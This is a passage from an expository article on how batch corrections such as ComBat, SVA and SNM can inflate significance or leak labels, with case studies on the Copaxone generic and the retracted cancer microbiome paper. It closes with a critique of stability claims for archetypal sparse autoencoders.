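ComBat assumes that a batch changes the level and the noise but not the size of the biological effects. Jodoin and colleagues show that this fails when a scanner scales those effects too. If a scanner multiplies everything by 1.5, a difference of 2 between old and young people becomes a difference of 3. ComBat has only one β for all batches, and δ rescales only the noise, so the corrected data from that scanner will not match the data from the others.

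Adding samples also changes the corrected values of the old ones, because ComBat estimates α, β and σ from all the samples together. A diagnostic score fitted to last year's corrected data may no longer fit after this year's patients are added. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* (Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore added an option that keeps one batch fixed and adjusts the others to match it. Tomo and Nakaki keep the old estimates of α, β and σ and calculate only the new batch's shifts and variances.

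### Protecting the group difference

Before running ComBat, an analyst has to decide whether to include the study groups in X. Leaving them out can remove part of a real difference between the groups. Suppose a gene's expression is 6 in every sample from group A and 0 in every sample from group B, and there are no batch effects. Batch 1 has five samples from A and one from B, and batch 2 has the reverse. The batch averages are 5 and 1, which looks like a batch effect of 4. If the analyst subtracts each batch's average, the difference between the groups falls from 6 to 3.3. With three or more groups, as Nygaard and colleagues show, the same subtraction can also create differences between groups that are alike.

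Including the groups in X, as ComBat's developers recommended at the time, avoids this bias. The regression then compares A with B within each batch, attributes that difference to the groups, and treats only the rest as a batch effect. Analysts would then run an ordinary statistical test on the corrected table, treating all the samples as one batch. Li and colleagues call this a two-step correction. A one-step correction leaves the data unchanged and includes the batch as a term in the test itself.

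The two-step method was popular because it lets one person clean the data and another analyze them with any software. But when the groups are unevenly distributed across batches, the second step produces p-values that are too small.

### Copaxone and its generic

Glatiramer acetate, which Teva sells as Copaxone, treats multiple sclerosis. It is a mixture of chains built from four amino acids, and current laboratory methods can't fully describe what is in it, so a manufacturer of a generic version can't simply show that its product contains the same molecule. In *Comparing the Biological Impact of Glatiramer Acetate*, Towfic, Funt and colleagues (2014) tried to compare the branded and generic versions by their effects on gene expression. The researchers worked for Teva and Immuneering.

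The researchers injected mice with glatiramer acetate, removed the spleens three days later, and exposed the spleen cells to various preparations for 24 hours. The main comparison was between 34 samples treated with Copaxone and 11 treated with Glatimer, a generic made by Natco Pharma in India. Another 60 or so samples received other treatments. Each microarray chip held six samples and was treated as a batch. The researchers ran ComBat with the treatments included in the design matrix X, then tested the corrected data for differences between the drugs. They reported hundreds of differences and concluded that Copaxone had more consistent effects and acted differently on regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

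Towfic and colleagues assigned the samples to chips at random, but this didn't produce a balanced design. There were 17 or 18 chips (the published accounts differ) and only 11 samples of the generic, so at least six chips had none. According to Nygaard and colleagues, several chips had only one of the two drugs.

Nygaard and colleagues repeated the analysis as the paper described it and found 2,011 genes that differed at a false discovery rate of 5%. When they instead analyzed the uncorrected data with the chip as a term in the test, they found only 11.

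The figure of 2,011 genes comes from the reanalysis by Nygaard and colleagues, not from the original study. The original team told them that it had preprocessed the arrays differently and had counted two technical replicates of each biological sample as separate observations. Such pseudoreplicates make a study look larger than it is, however batches are handled. Both the batch adjustment and the pseudoreplicates may therefore have inflated confidence in the original differences. But the technical replicates can't explain the gap between 2,011 and 11, since the 11 also came from the reanalysis.

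Nygaard and colleagues also ran a null test using the worked example in ComBat's software package, which showed users how to correct a dataset and then test it. They replaced the real data with random numbers but kept everything else, including each sample's batch and group. The p-values should have been evenly spread, but too many were small because the procedure had inflated the test statistic by a roughly constant factor. The team repeated the test with the layouts of the drug study and another published experiment. Li and colleagues later ran their own simulation based on the drug study and found that ComBat greatly exaggerated the significance of differences.

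None of this shows that the two drugs have the same effects. A test with a separate term for each chip uses only the chips that contain both drugs, so it has little power in this design, and its count of 11 genes could be too low. The original team defended its work in a letter to the journal (Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind, *Letter to the Editor response*, 2016). Li and colleagues mention that mixed-effects models have also found genes that differ in this dataset. These models treat chip effects as random draws from a distribution, so they can also use comparisons between chips, as long as the chip effects are unrelated to the drugs. The number of genes that truly differ remains uncertain, but the 2,011 are clearly not reliable evidence.

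### Where the false confidence comes from

An estimated batch effect contains an error, and subtracting the estimate puts that error into every sample in the batch. In the layout with five samples from A and one from B in batch 1, and the reverse in batch 2, suppose that there is no group difference, no batch effect and almost no noise. Every sample reads 0, except that the single B sample in batch 1 reads −6 because of some accident:

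| Samples | Original reading | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, five from A | 0 | 1.5 |
| Batch 1, one from B | −6 | −4.5 |
| Batch 2, one from A | 0 | −1.5 |
| Batch 2, five from B | 0 | −1.5 |
| Average of A minus average of B | 1 | 3 |

The difference between A and B is 6 in batch 1 and 0 in batch 2, so the regression estimates a group difference of 3. Given that difference, it estimates that batch 1 reads 3 lower than batch 2, and the correction raises every sample in batch 1 relative to those in batch 2. Most of the raised samples belong to A, so one bad reading has shifted all twelve samples in a way that separates the groups.

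A one-step analysis would also give an estimate of 3, so the number is not a mistake. Estimates in this layout are unreliable because batch 1 has only one B sample to compare against, and a one-step analysis takes that unreliability into account. After a two-step correction, however, the table shows six samples from each group, with no sign that the comparison depended so heavily on two of them.

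The size of the error follows from ν, which was about 1.67 for this layout in the first section. The true variance of the estimated difference is σ²/ν. A test that ignores batches sees only the totals, six and six, and replaces ν with

$$\nu_0 = \frac{1}{1/6 + 1/6} = 3$$

The test therefore calculates a variance of σ²/3 when the true variance is σ²/1.67, which is 1.8 times as large. If both batches were a hundred times bigger, ν would be 167 and ν₀ would be 300, so the ratio would still be 1.8. A larger study estimates the batch effects more accurately, but the variance the test calculates shrinks by the same factor as the true variance, so the exaggeration stays the same. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this with random data for 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

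A factor of 1.8 may not sound like much, but its effect grows as the p-values get smaller. Assuming normally distributed noise and a reasonably large sample, a gene with no real difference will pass the usual thresholds this often:

| Threshold for p | Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

At the strictest threshold, false positives are about a hundred times as common as they should be. A study of 20,000 genes would have about 20 false positives instead of the expected 0.2. Genomic studies rely on very small p-values because they test so many genes, so this error affects them more than it would a study with a single outcome.

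The same formula agrees well with simulations by Li and colleagues, who used the layout of the bladder cancer study. Its five batches contained 11, 14, 0, 0 and 15 cancer samples and 0, 4, 4, 5 and 4 controls. Only two batches had both cancer samples and controls, so ν is about 6.3, while ν₀ is 11.9. The ratio of 1.9 implies a false-positive rate of 15.5% at the 5% threshold. When the simulated batches differed in their averages but not in their variances, ComBat followed by an ordinary test gave false-positive rates of 14.6% with small shifts and 15.5% with large ones.

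ComBat's shrinkage helps when the data have no batch effects. In simulations of this case, the false-positive rate was only 5.6%, presumably because the program estimated shifts close to zero and changed the data little.

The ratio of ν₀ to ν does not explain every difference between the two methods. An experiment in the ComBat paper compared cells with and without an active TAL1 gene. Its three batches had 6, 3 and 9 treated samples and 2, 4 and 6 controls, which gives a ratio of only 1.06. Yet Nygaard and colleagues found 1,003 differing probes (the spots on the chip that measure genes) with the two-step method and 377 with the one-step method. The p-values were fairly similar, so many probes may have been close to the cutoff. Unlike a simple batch term, ComBat also evens out the batches' variances, so some of the missing probes could be real differences that the one-step test was too weak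 to find. And the third batch consisted of technical replicates of samples from the other two, which neither analysis should have treated as new samples. The drop from 1,003 to 377 is therefore much weaker evidence of false findings than the drop from 2,011 to 11.

### Balance, one-step tests and a corrected two-step method

Nygaard and colleagues recommend above all a balanced design, in which ν equals ν₀ and the errors in the estimated batch effects cancel out of the comparison. For existing unbalanced data, they advise including the batch in the test. Analysts can also calculate ν₀/ν for a published study to judge how far to trust it, if the paper reports how many samples from each group were in each batch.

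Including the batch in the test has two drawbacks. Some analyses, such as clustering or training a classifier, have no simple place for a batch term, so they need a corrected table. A batch term also accounts only for shifts between batches, so the test can give wrong results if some batches are much noisier than others.

Li and colleagues, including Johnson, the first author of the ComBat paper, developed ComBat+Cor, a two-step method that avoids the false confidence. Subtracting a common estimate makes the corrected samples correlated, but an ordinary test assumes that they are independent. The pattern of these correlations depends only on which samples belong to which batch and group, so it can be calculated without the readings. ComBat+Cor runs ComBat as usual, calculates the correlations, and then uses generalized least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated errors.

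Removing the batch averages also removes some information, which leaves the correlation matrix without the inverse that the regression needs. To fix this, Li and colleagues in effect add a little random noise. For n samples they recommend between 0.1/n and 1/n, or 0.17% to 1.7% for the 57 samples in the bladder study. With far too little noise (0.001%), the method found as few as 18% of the real differences in some simulations.

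The figures below come from their simulations of the bladder study's layout, with small shifts between batches, 2,000 genes that truly differed and 18,000 that did not. Each cell gives the false-positive rate at the 5% threshold, then the share of real differences the method found.

| Method | Equal noise in all batches | Slightly unequal noise | Very unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 34.0%, 97.8% | 33.3%, 97.3% | 22.6%, 93.1% |
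| Batch included in the test | 5.2%, 98.8% | 5.1%, 98.5% | 8.1%, 90.0% |
| ComBat, then an ordinary test | 14.6%, 99.7% | 18.3%, 99.6% | 3.4%, 98.2% |
| ComBat+Cor with 1% noise | 2.7%, 98.7% | 4.8%, 98.6% | 0.6%, 94.0% |

Ignoring the batches was by far the worst choice, so the problem with the two-step method is no reason to leave data uncorrected. With equal or slightly unequal noise, the one-step test did about as well as ComBat+Cor and is much simpler. With very unequal noise, plain ComBat did best, and ComBat+Cor became too conservative. Li and colleagues recommend plain ComBat for that situation and for balanced designs. However, they simulated the data from ComBat's model, which probably favors methods based on it. An analyst also has to judge from the data how unequal the noise is before choosing a method.

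In the slightly unequal case, the ordinary test after ComBat reported 3,264 genes at an intended false discovery rate of 5%, but 1,286 of them (39%) were false positives. ComBat+Cor reported 2,001 genes, of which 75 were false positives. When Li and colleagues compared Copaxone with Glatimer, the ordinary test after ComBat found 1,928 genes that differed, and ComBat+Cor found none.

The developers of ComBat's software package changed its documentation in response to Nygaard and colleagues, but the older practice continues. *Integrative Transcriptomics Uncovers IFN-β Signature and IFITM3 as Putative Molecular Mediator*, a 2026 study of another multiple sclerosis drug, combined two datasets with ComBat while preserving the effect of treatment, then tested the corrected table. This may have done little harm, depending on how evenly the treated and untreated patients were divided between the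 two datasets.

### Batches without labels

ComBat requires a batch label for each sample. Laboratories do not always record these labels, and the ones they record may be only a rough proxy for the source of the problem. For instance, a scan date may stand in for an unrecorded change in temperature. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) estimates unwanted variation directly from the measurements, producing surrogate variables that analysts can use in place of batch labels. Bioconductor's *sva* package includes both SVA and ComBat.

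In layout B from the first section, each group had one reading of 20 from Monday and one of 30 from Tuesday. Subtracting each group's average of 25 leaves −5, +5, −5 and +5. In one gene this could be noise, but if thousands of genes have the same pattern across the four samples, something must have affected them together. That pattern becomes a surrogate variable, which the analyst includes in the test like a batch label, without needing to know that the day caused it. In layout A, where all the ill people came on Tuesday, subtracting the group averages leaves only zeros, so there is no pattern to find when batch and illness are perfectly confounded.

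An analyst first writes down a model of the effects to preserve. SVA removes those effects, extracts the main patterns that many genes share in the remaining data, and uses random permutations to decide how many patterns to keep. In *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015) applied SVA to human stem cells that were developing toward different tissues. Before correction, the second principal component of the data followed the scan date. SVA found 27 surrogate variables, and after they were removed, the samples no longer grouped by date. Differences between treatments also became much clearer. For the gene OLFML1, the p-value fell from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²⁹. However, nobody had previously linked this gene to the development of nerve tissue, so there is no independent evidence that the smaller p-value is better.

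SVA can't distinguish a laboratory artifact from a biological difference that the analyst left out of the model. Jaffe and colleagues first set it to preserve only the effect of treatment. In the original data, readings for RPS4Y1, a gene on the Y chromosome, were more than 256 times as high in cell lines from males as in those from females. The correction removed this difference. A person's sex affects many genes at once, just as a bad reagent does, so SVA classified it as unwanted variation. The correction also removed the effect of having zero, one or two copies of the gene GSTT1. Adding sex or copy number to the model preserved the corresponding effect.

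The correction also hid differences between cell lines. Several lines had failed to switch on PAX6, a gene that normally becomes active as cells develop toward nerve tissue, but this was no longer visible in the corrected data. This would mislead someone studying why some cell lines respond to a treatment and others don't, though it doesn't matter for estimating the treatment's average effect.

SVA-corrected tables carry the same risk of false confidence as ComBat-corrected ones. Jaffe and colleagues therefore use them only for plots, and include the surrogate variables in the statistical test when they look for genes whose activity differs. They also warn that a new question requires a new correction of the original data. They reprocessed a public dataset on the human brain from before birth to old age, removing 31 surrogate variables where an earlier analysis had removed two. The new version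 shows more clearly how the average activity of each gene changes with age, and they advise against using it for anything else.

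## The cancer microbiome: a correction that wrote the answer into the data

In the Copaxone comparison, ComBat led to p-values that were too small. A correction can do more damage when a machine-learning program is trained on the corrected data, because the program will use any pattern that separates the groups, including one that the correction created. This seems to have happened in a study of tumor microbes that was cited more than 600 times. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for traces of microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of sequencing data from thousands of cancer patients. They reported distinct microbial signatures in 32 of 33 cancer types and proposed using such signatures to diagnose cancer from blood.

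### From sequencing reads to a classifier

About 7% of the reads in TCGA did not match the human genome. Poore and colleagues compared these reads with nearly 60,000 microbial genomes using Kraken, a fast matching program. This gave them a table of counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples. Eight sequencing centers had produced the data from tissue collected at 191 hospitals and other sites, and the counts varied with both sequencing center and collection site.

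To correct the table, they first used Voom to put the counts on a logarithmic scale, relative to each sample's total. They then used supervised normalization of microarrays (SNM) to estimate and remove the effects of the center, the collection site and three other technical variables, while preserving the effect of a variable that the analyst chooses. They trained classifiers on the corrected data to distinguish each cancer type from all the others. Each classifier consisted of many small decision trees, which sort samples by whether a value is above or below a threshold. Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

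To validate their results, Poore and colleagues removed suspected contaminants, discarding about 92% of the reads in the strictest version. They also randomly split the samples into two halves, normalized each half separately, and tested the classifiers from each half on the other. Accuracy hardly changed. But both halves came from the same centers and hospitals and went through the same procedure, so an artifact of the normalization would probably appear in both.

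### Human reads counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two separate errors. The first affected the raw counts. Human reads can fail to match the human reference genome because older references were incomplete. Many draft bacterial genomes also contain human DNA by mistake. Since the Kraken database did not include the human genome, Kraken assigned human reads to these bacteria.

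Poore and colleagues counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads in the bladder cancer samples, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36. Across the three cancer types they reanalyzed, between 93% and 98.5% of the original counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high. When they matched the reads from one bladder tumor against a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, they got 1.43 million matches. Adding the human genome to the database reduced this to about 10,800.

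Inflated counts alone would not create a signature for each cancer, because human reads could inflate the counts in every cancer to a similar degree. The second error is more relevant to batch correction, and it affected even genera with no reads.

### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumors

*Hepandensovirus* infects shrimp. In the raw table, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from it, and the remaining sample had two. None of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, had any. After normalization, 71 of those 79 samples had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the collection had a value that low.

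A classifier that labels every sample at or below this value as adrenocortical carcinoma would therefore flag 148 samples, 71 of them correctly. It would detect 90% of these cancers and wrongly flag only 0.4% of the other samples, using a column that originally held almost all zeros. *Hepandensovirus* was in fact the most important feature in the classifier that Poore and colleagues trained for this cancer on their most strictly decontaminated data.

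To test how much accuracy such artifacts could produce, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 genera and 12,803 tumor samples for which every raw count was zero. They then trained classifiers on the corresponding normalized values, using the original code. The median classifier recognized 94% of the samples of its cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 classifiers, 14 had an AUROC at least as high as the published ones. The raw data contained no information, so all of this accuracy came from the normalization. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, although it doesn't show that the original classifiers relied only on such artifacts.

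### How a correction can reveal the label

The clearest way this could happen is if the analyst names cancer type as the variable to preserve. When cancer types and batches nearly coincide, SNM can leave false group differences in the table, as the correction did in the earlier twelve-sample example. A microbiome table has hundreds of columns, each with its own false difference, and a classifier can combine these differences to predict cancer type. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage because information about the label has entered the data used to predict it.

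Tonkin-Hill (2023), in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, showed this effect in simulated counts for 500 species in 200 samples. The samples came from four batches, and the two disease labels were unrelated to the counts. With randomly assigned labels, SNM removed the batch effects and added no visible signal. In a second simulation, two batches had only disease A, and disease B was five times as likely as A in the other two. After SNM, the samples clustered by disease. In this layout, ν₀ is about 3.5 times ν, compared with 1.8 times in the example with twelve samples.

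However, Poore and colleagues gave SNM sample type as the variable to preserve, and did not give it the cancer types. Sample type had seven categories, such as primary tumor, normal tissue and blood. They explain that they could not use cancer type because some cancers had been sequenced at only one center, which completely confounded cancer type with sequencing center.

Classifiers that separate tumors from normal tissue predict sample type, so normalization could have leaked the answer to them directly. In the head and neck cancer data, all 906 samples had zero reads from a virus called *Mulikevirus*, but after normalization, nearly all the tumors had higher values for it than the normal samples.

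Cancer type could have leaked only indirectly, through the centers and hospitals. A simplified example shows how this is possible even when the program has no labels. Suppose that hospital X treats only adrenal cancer, hospital Y treats only other cancers, and the correction subtracts each hospital's average:

| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Nine samples at 0, one at 10 | Ten samples at 0 |
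| Hospital average | 1 | 0 |
| After correction | Nine samples at −1, one at 9 | Ten samples at 0 |

Before the correction, a threshold could pick out only one of the ten adrenal cancers without false alarms. Afterwards, a threshold of −0.5 picks out nine. Both hospitals now average 0, as intended, so a test that compares averages would find no difference. But a decision tree uses thresholds, and it can separate the hospitals because the correction changed the original zeros to a different value for each one.

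The example requires one sample with a reading above zero, and the adrenal samples had no *Hepandensovirus* reads. But the first normalization step adjusts each value according to the rest of the sample, so two zeros can already differ before SNM begins. Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know precisely where the procedure went wrong, and nobody seems to have traced the value 3.078874655 to a particular step.

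### The reply

Most of the original team defended the findings in a reanalysis (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*). To test the normalization, they trained classifiers within each of seven sequencing centers, once on the raw counts and once on the normalized values. The two versions were about equally accurate and relied on similar genera. The team concedes that correcting for center and hospital could in theory have introduced information about cancer type, but considers the practical effect minimal.

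This comparison shows that the raw counts also differ between cancers, so the normalization can't be the only source of the signal. It doesn't show that the signal comes from microbes in the tumors. Samples from one center still came from different hospitals, which may have had different contaminants, and the raw counts included the human reads. The comparison also doesn't explain why classifiers worked on genera without any reads.

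On the first error, Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequence in only about 1% of the genomes in their database. Their classifiers were about as accurate after they removed all 145 affected genera. They attribute the lower counts that Gihawi and colleagues obtained mainly to a newer human reference genome that was not available in 2020. This is a fair defense of the original team's care, but it also implies that most of the reads in question were human.

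They then repeated the analysis without the disputed steps. They removed human reads with several newer references, cleaned the microbial database, kept only species whose genomes were well covered, and replaced Voom and SNM with ConQuR, a correction method designed for microbiome data. Classifiers could still tell 24 cancer types apart, with an average accuracy per type of 79% for tumors and 75% for blood. They were less consistent at telling tumors from normal tissue of the same organ, beating chance for liver and stomach cancer, for example, but not for lung adenocarcinoma or the most common kidney cancer. Hospital differences should matter less in this comparison, so the weaker results suggest that hospitals or organs may account for part of the signal between cancer types.

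Tonkin-Hill tried to remove those influences by using normal tissue from the same organ and center to estimate what was not specific to the tumor. A classifier for 16 cancer types was then right only 6% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would have been right 11% of the time. This result is probably unreliable as evidence against a signal, because the published code appears to compare predictions listed in cross-validation fold order with labels listed in sample order, which would reduce any classifier to chance. Tonkin-Hill also cautions that normal tissue near a tumor may contain the same microbes, so the method could remove a real signal.

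### Retractions and later reanalyses

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert reviewers examined the criticisms and the reply and confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* that Rob Knight, who led the study, accepted that the retraction was warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true.

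More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. In one, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin predicted patients' survival and drug response from the normalized table. After the *Nature* retraction, they reanalyzed their data with an updated method, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew the paper (2025, *Retraction Note*). Another study had linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer in the *Hepandensovirus* example. Its journal published an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024) while the authors reanalyzed their data.

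A follow-up study of fungi in TCGA, by a team that included some of the same researchers, improved the removal of human reads but kept Voom and SNM. Coster, Margalit and colleagues (2024), in *Race-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, found that the follow-up study's bacterial counts were much closer to those of Gihawi and colleagues. The false signals from the normalization remained. A fungus called *Parastagonospora* was the third most important feature for telling prostate tumors from normal tissue, although the 666 samples contained only one read from it in total. For their own analysis, Coster and colleagues used 14 combinations of other methods and accepted only differences that appeared with all of them. This protects against the quirks of any one method, but not against a confounded design that biases the results of all 14.

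*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recount, covering 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. The team, which overlaps with Gihawi's, found that half of the 2020 counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. Some known links between microbes and cancer were still clear. Of 64 cervical tumors, 50 had more than 1,000 reads from a strain of human papillomavirus, compared with one of 66 non-tumor samples. But most of the common species live on skin, in the mouth or in the gut, or are frequent laboratory contaminants, and the team found no evidence of a microbial community in any cancer type.

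Ge and colleagues left out TCGA's RNA samples, which made up almost three quarters of the original study. Laboratories had prepared these samples by capturing RNA molecules that have a long tail, which bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacteria in them are almost certainly contaminants. Yet Sepich-Poore and colleagues could also use RNA samples to tell cancer types apart. If Ge and colleagues are right that the bacteria in these samples are contaminants, accurate classification is not good evidence that microbes live in the tumors.

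A September 2026 review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* by Pourbahrighesmat, Tojjari and colleagues, treats bacterial signatures in the stool of colorectal cancer patients as fairly well replicated, but weak microbial signals from inside tumors as contested.

### Eight corrections for batches that did not exist

In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested eight corrections on data without a batch effect, whereas Gihawi and colleagues tested one on data without a biological signal. Single-cell sequencing measures gene expression in individual cells, so the table has a row for each cell. Analysts usually find each cell's nearest neighbors (the cells with the most similar expression), group the cells into clusters that should correspond to cell types, and look for genes whose expression differs between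 clusters.

Antonsson and Melsted took public data on human blood and intestine and on mouse brain and heart. They randomly labelled half the cells in each dataset as batch A and half as batch B, applied each correction, and repeated this 25 times. Because the labels meant nothing, a good method should have left the data almost unchanged. They measured changes in the cells' neighbors, the clusters and the differentially expressed genes. They compared clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

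| Method | What it corrects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | A compressed version of the data | Clusters changed little (index 0.92 for blood), and the list of differing genes changed least |
| ComBat | Expression values | Clusters changed little (0.93), but some tests found far too many differing genes |
| Seurat | Expression values | Clusters changed somewhat (0.82), with far too many differing genes |
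| MNN | Expression values | Extra clusters, new neighbors and far too many differing genes |
| ComBat-seq | Expression values | Extra clusters, some containing mostly one false batch |
| BBKNN | The network of neighbors | Extra clusters, and about half of the original differing genes lost in mouse brain |
| LIGER | A compressed version of the data | Among the largest changes in clusters, and new neighbors |
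| SCVI | A compressed version and the expression values | Among the largest changes in clusters, and new neighbors |

Some of these changes were very large. In the blood data, 154 or 179 genes differed between two types of immune cell before correction, depending on whether the test included the false batch. After correction with MNN or Seurat, more than 800 did. In the intestine data, a test that included the batch found about 200 differing genes before correction and about 1,900 of a possible 2,000 after ComBat, MNN or Seurat. After correction with SCVI, LIGER or MNN, a typical cell kept none of its 30 nearest neighbors.

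For comparison, Antonsson and Melsted also discarded half the sequencing reads from one batch. Only Harmony and ComBat consistently changed the clusters less than discarding the reads did. Harmony corrects less where the batches are already well mixed, and it did worse when the researchers tried to turn this off. Most of the false differences after MNN, Seurat and ComBat disappeared when the researchers used the corrected data only to form clusters and ran the tests on the original expression values. This agrees with the previous section's advice to keep corrected tables out of the final test.

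Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony, although they say in their discussion that Harmony and ComBat were the two methods that added the fewest artifacts. The difference between the two comes mainly from the gene tests, where Harmony has an advantage because it never alters the expression values. A program that did nothing would also get a perfect score, so the test can rule out a method but can't show that a method removes real batch effects. Antonsson and Melsted note that newer methods have done better than ComBat at removing them.

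Random labels also give each false batch about the same mix of cell types. In Tonkin-Hill's simulation, SNM passed when the batches were balanced but failed when disease and batch were correlated. A method could therefore pass Antonsson and Melsted's test and still leak labels in a study like TCGA.

Both cases support testing a correction on data with nothing to correct before trusting it on real data. One version of this test assigns false batches to good data to see whether the correction damages it. The other keeps the study's actual batches and groups but replaces the measurements with values that contain no signal, as Nygaard and colleagues did with random numbers, and runs the analysis through to the final test or classifier. Poore and colleagues could have done this without simulating anything, because their raw table contained 170 genera with no reads in any of 16,567 samples.

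## Archetypal dictionaries: stability that came from the starting point

Researchers have proposed several ways to make SAE dictionaries depend less on the seed, but these need the same scrutiny as a batch correction, because a change in training can make runs agree without making any of them more accurate. In its first tests, the archetypal SAE raised the average cosine similarity between matched features from about 0.54 to 0.93. A later analysis traced much of this kind of agreement to a shared starting point, which is similar to the problem of the shared seed in Gemma Scope.

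### Features built from data points

An ordinary SAE can point a decoder vector in any direction, including directions that the model's activations never take. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, argue that this freedom lets small changes in the data or the starting weights produce very different dictionaries. Their remedy adapts archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. Each decoder vector has to be a weighted average of fixed reference points c₁, c₂ and so on:

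$$v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the reference points. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as its corners.

Ideally the reference points would be the activations themselves, but the vision model DINOv2 produces more than 250 million of them from the ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues therefore used the k-means algorithm to group the activations into 32,000 clusters, and took the average of each cluster (its centroid) as a reference point. Training changes the weights w but not the centroids. Because the centroids lie inside the cloud of data, their hull is too small for good reconstruction. A relaxed version adds a learned correction of limited length to each decoder vector.

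The relaxed version seemed to gain stability with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. On DINOv2, with 2,000 features and four runs, matched features had an average cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK and 0.710 for ReLU. It explained 89.3% of the variance, and TopK explained 89.5%. Two older dictionary learning methods were about as stable as the archetypal SAE, but they explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

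It isn't obvious why the hull should have this effect. In the plane example from the seed experiments, the data were spread evenly over all directions, so their centroids would form a ring. Weighted averages of points on a ring can point in any direction, so the hull would allow dictionary A, dictionary B and every rotation between them. The instability in that example comes from a choice among directions found in the data, and the hull doesn't rule those out.

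### Two runs from one set of centroids

Brzozowski and Chung found a simpler explanation in how training begins. In the published code, each feature starts with a weight of 1 on the centroid with the same number, zero on all the others, and no correction. Every run uses the same centroids, so the decoders of two runs are identical before training, although their encoders differ.

They use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for the convergence of runs that started from different points. Only stabilization shows that both runs learned the same features because of the data. Two ordinary SAEs trained with the same seed and data order would agree perfectly at the end, however poor their features were.

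To separate the effect of the hull from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung adapted a notebook published by Fel and colleagues that uses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. They repeated the experiment on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The distance between two dictionaries is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the features paired by Hungarian matching, so identical dictionaries score 0.

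| Kind of SAE | Vision: distance | Vision: explained variance | Language: distance | Language: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal with its constraints removed | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| Ordinary TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

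With the same starting point, the runs ended closer together without the hull than with it. The hull also made reconstruction worse, especially on the language model. The last two rows match exactly because an archetypal SAE without its constraints is an ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids. The two ablations therefore provide one piece of evidence and a check on the code.

Brzozowski and Chung measured an archetypal distance of 0.243, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.757, well below the published 0.927. They used a single class of images, centered the data, and didn't search for better settings. But their ordinary SAE with a centroid start reached 0.932 without any hull, so a shared start can produce agreement as high as the published figure.

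### The distance during training

If two runs start in the same place, the distance between them at the end shows how far they have drifted apart. If they start in different places, it shows how far they still are from converging. Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend plotting the distance throughout training. They did this for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features, k = 20 and 50 million tokens, using the distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run:

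| Kind of SAE | Distance at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0 | About 0 |
| Archetypal, random start | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary TopK, random start | High | 0.17 |

Archetypal SAEs trained from different starting points converge, but they ended about twice as far apart as ordinary SAEs. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that the hull stabilizes training.

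This test doesn't quite show how much the method helps in practice. For the random start, Brzozowski and Chung drew random weights and corrections but kept the same centroids. Random blends of thousands of centroids may be an unusually bad starting point, which could slow convergence. Two laboratories following the original procedure would each compute centroids from their own data, and nobody appears to have compared such runs. Fel and colleagues mention a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data, but centroids from samples that overlap so much would probably be similar too.

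Fifty million tokens is also a short training run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2 for between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early on and then leveled off at about 8%, so even very long training only partly stabilizes an ordinary dictionary.

Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. They could argue that the fixed start is part of the method, since anyone who reuses the centroids will get a similar dictionary, which would help keep features comparable between runs. But an ordinary SAE can start from the same centroids and reconstruct better. With either method, agreement between runs that share a starting point isn't evidence that the features belong to the model.

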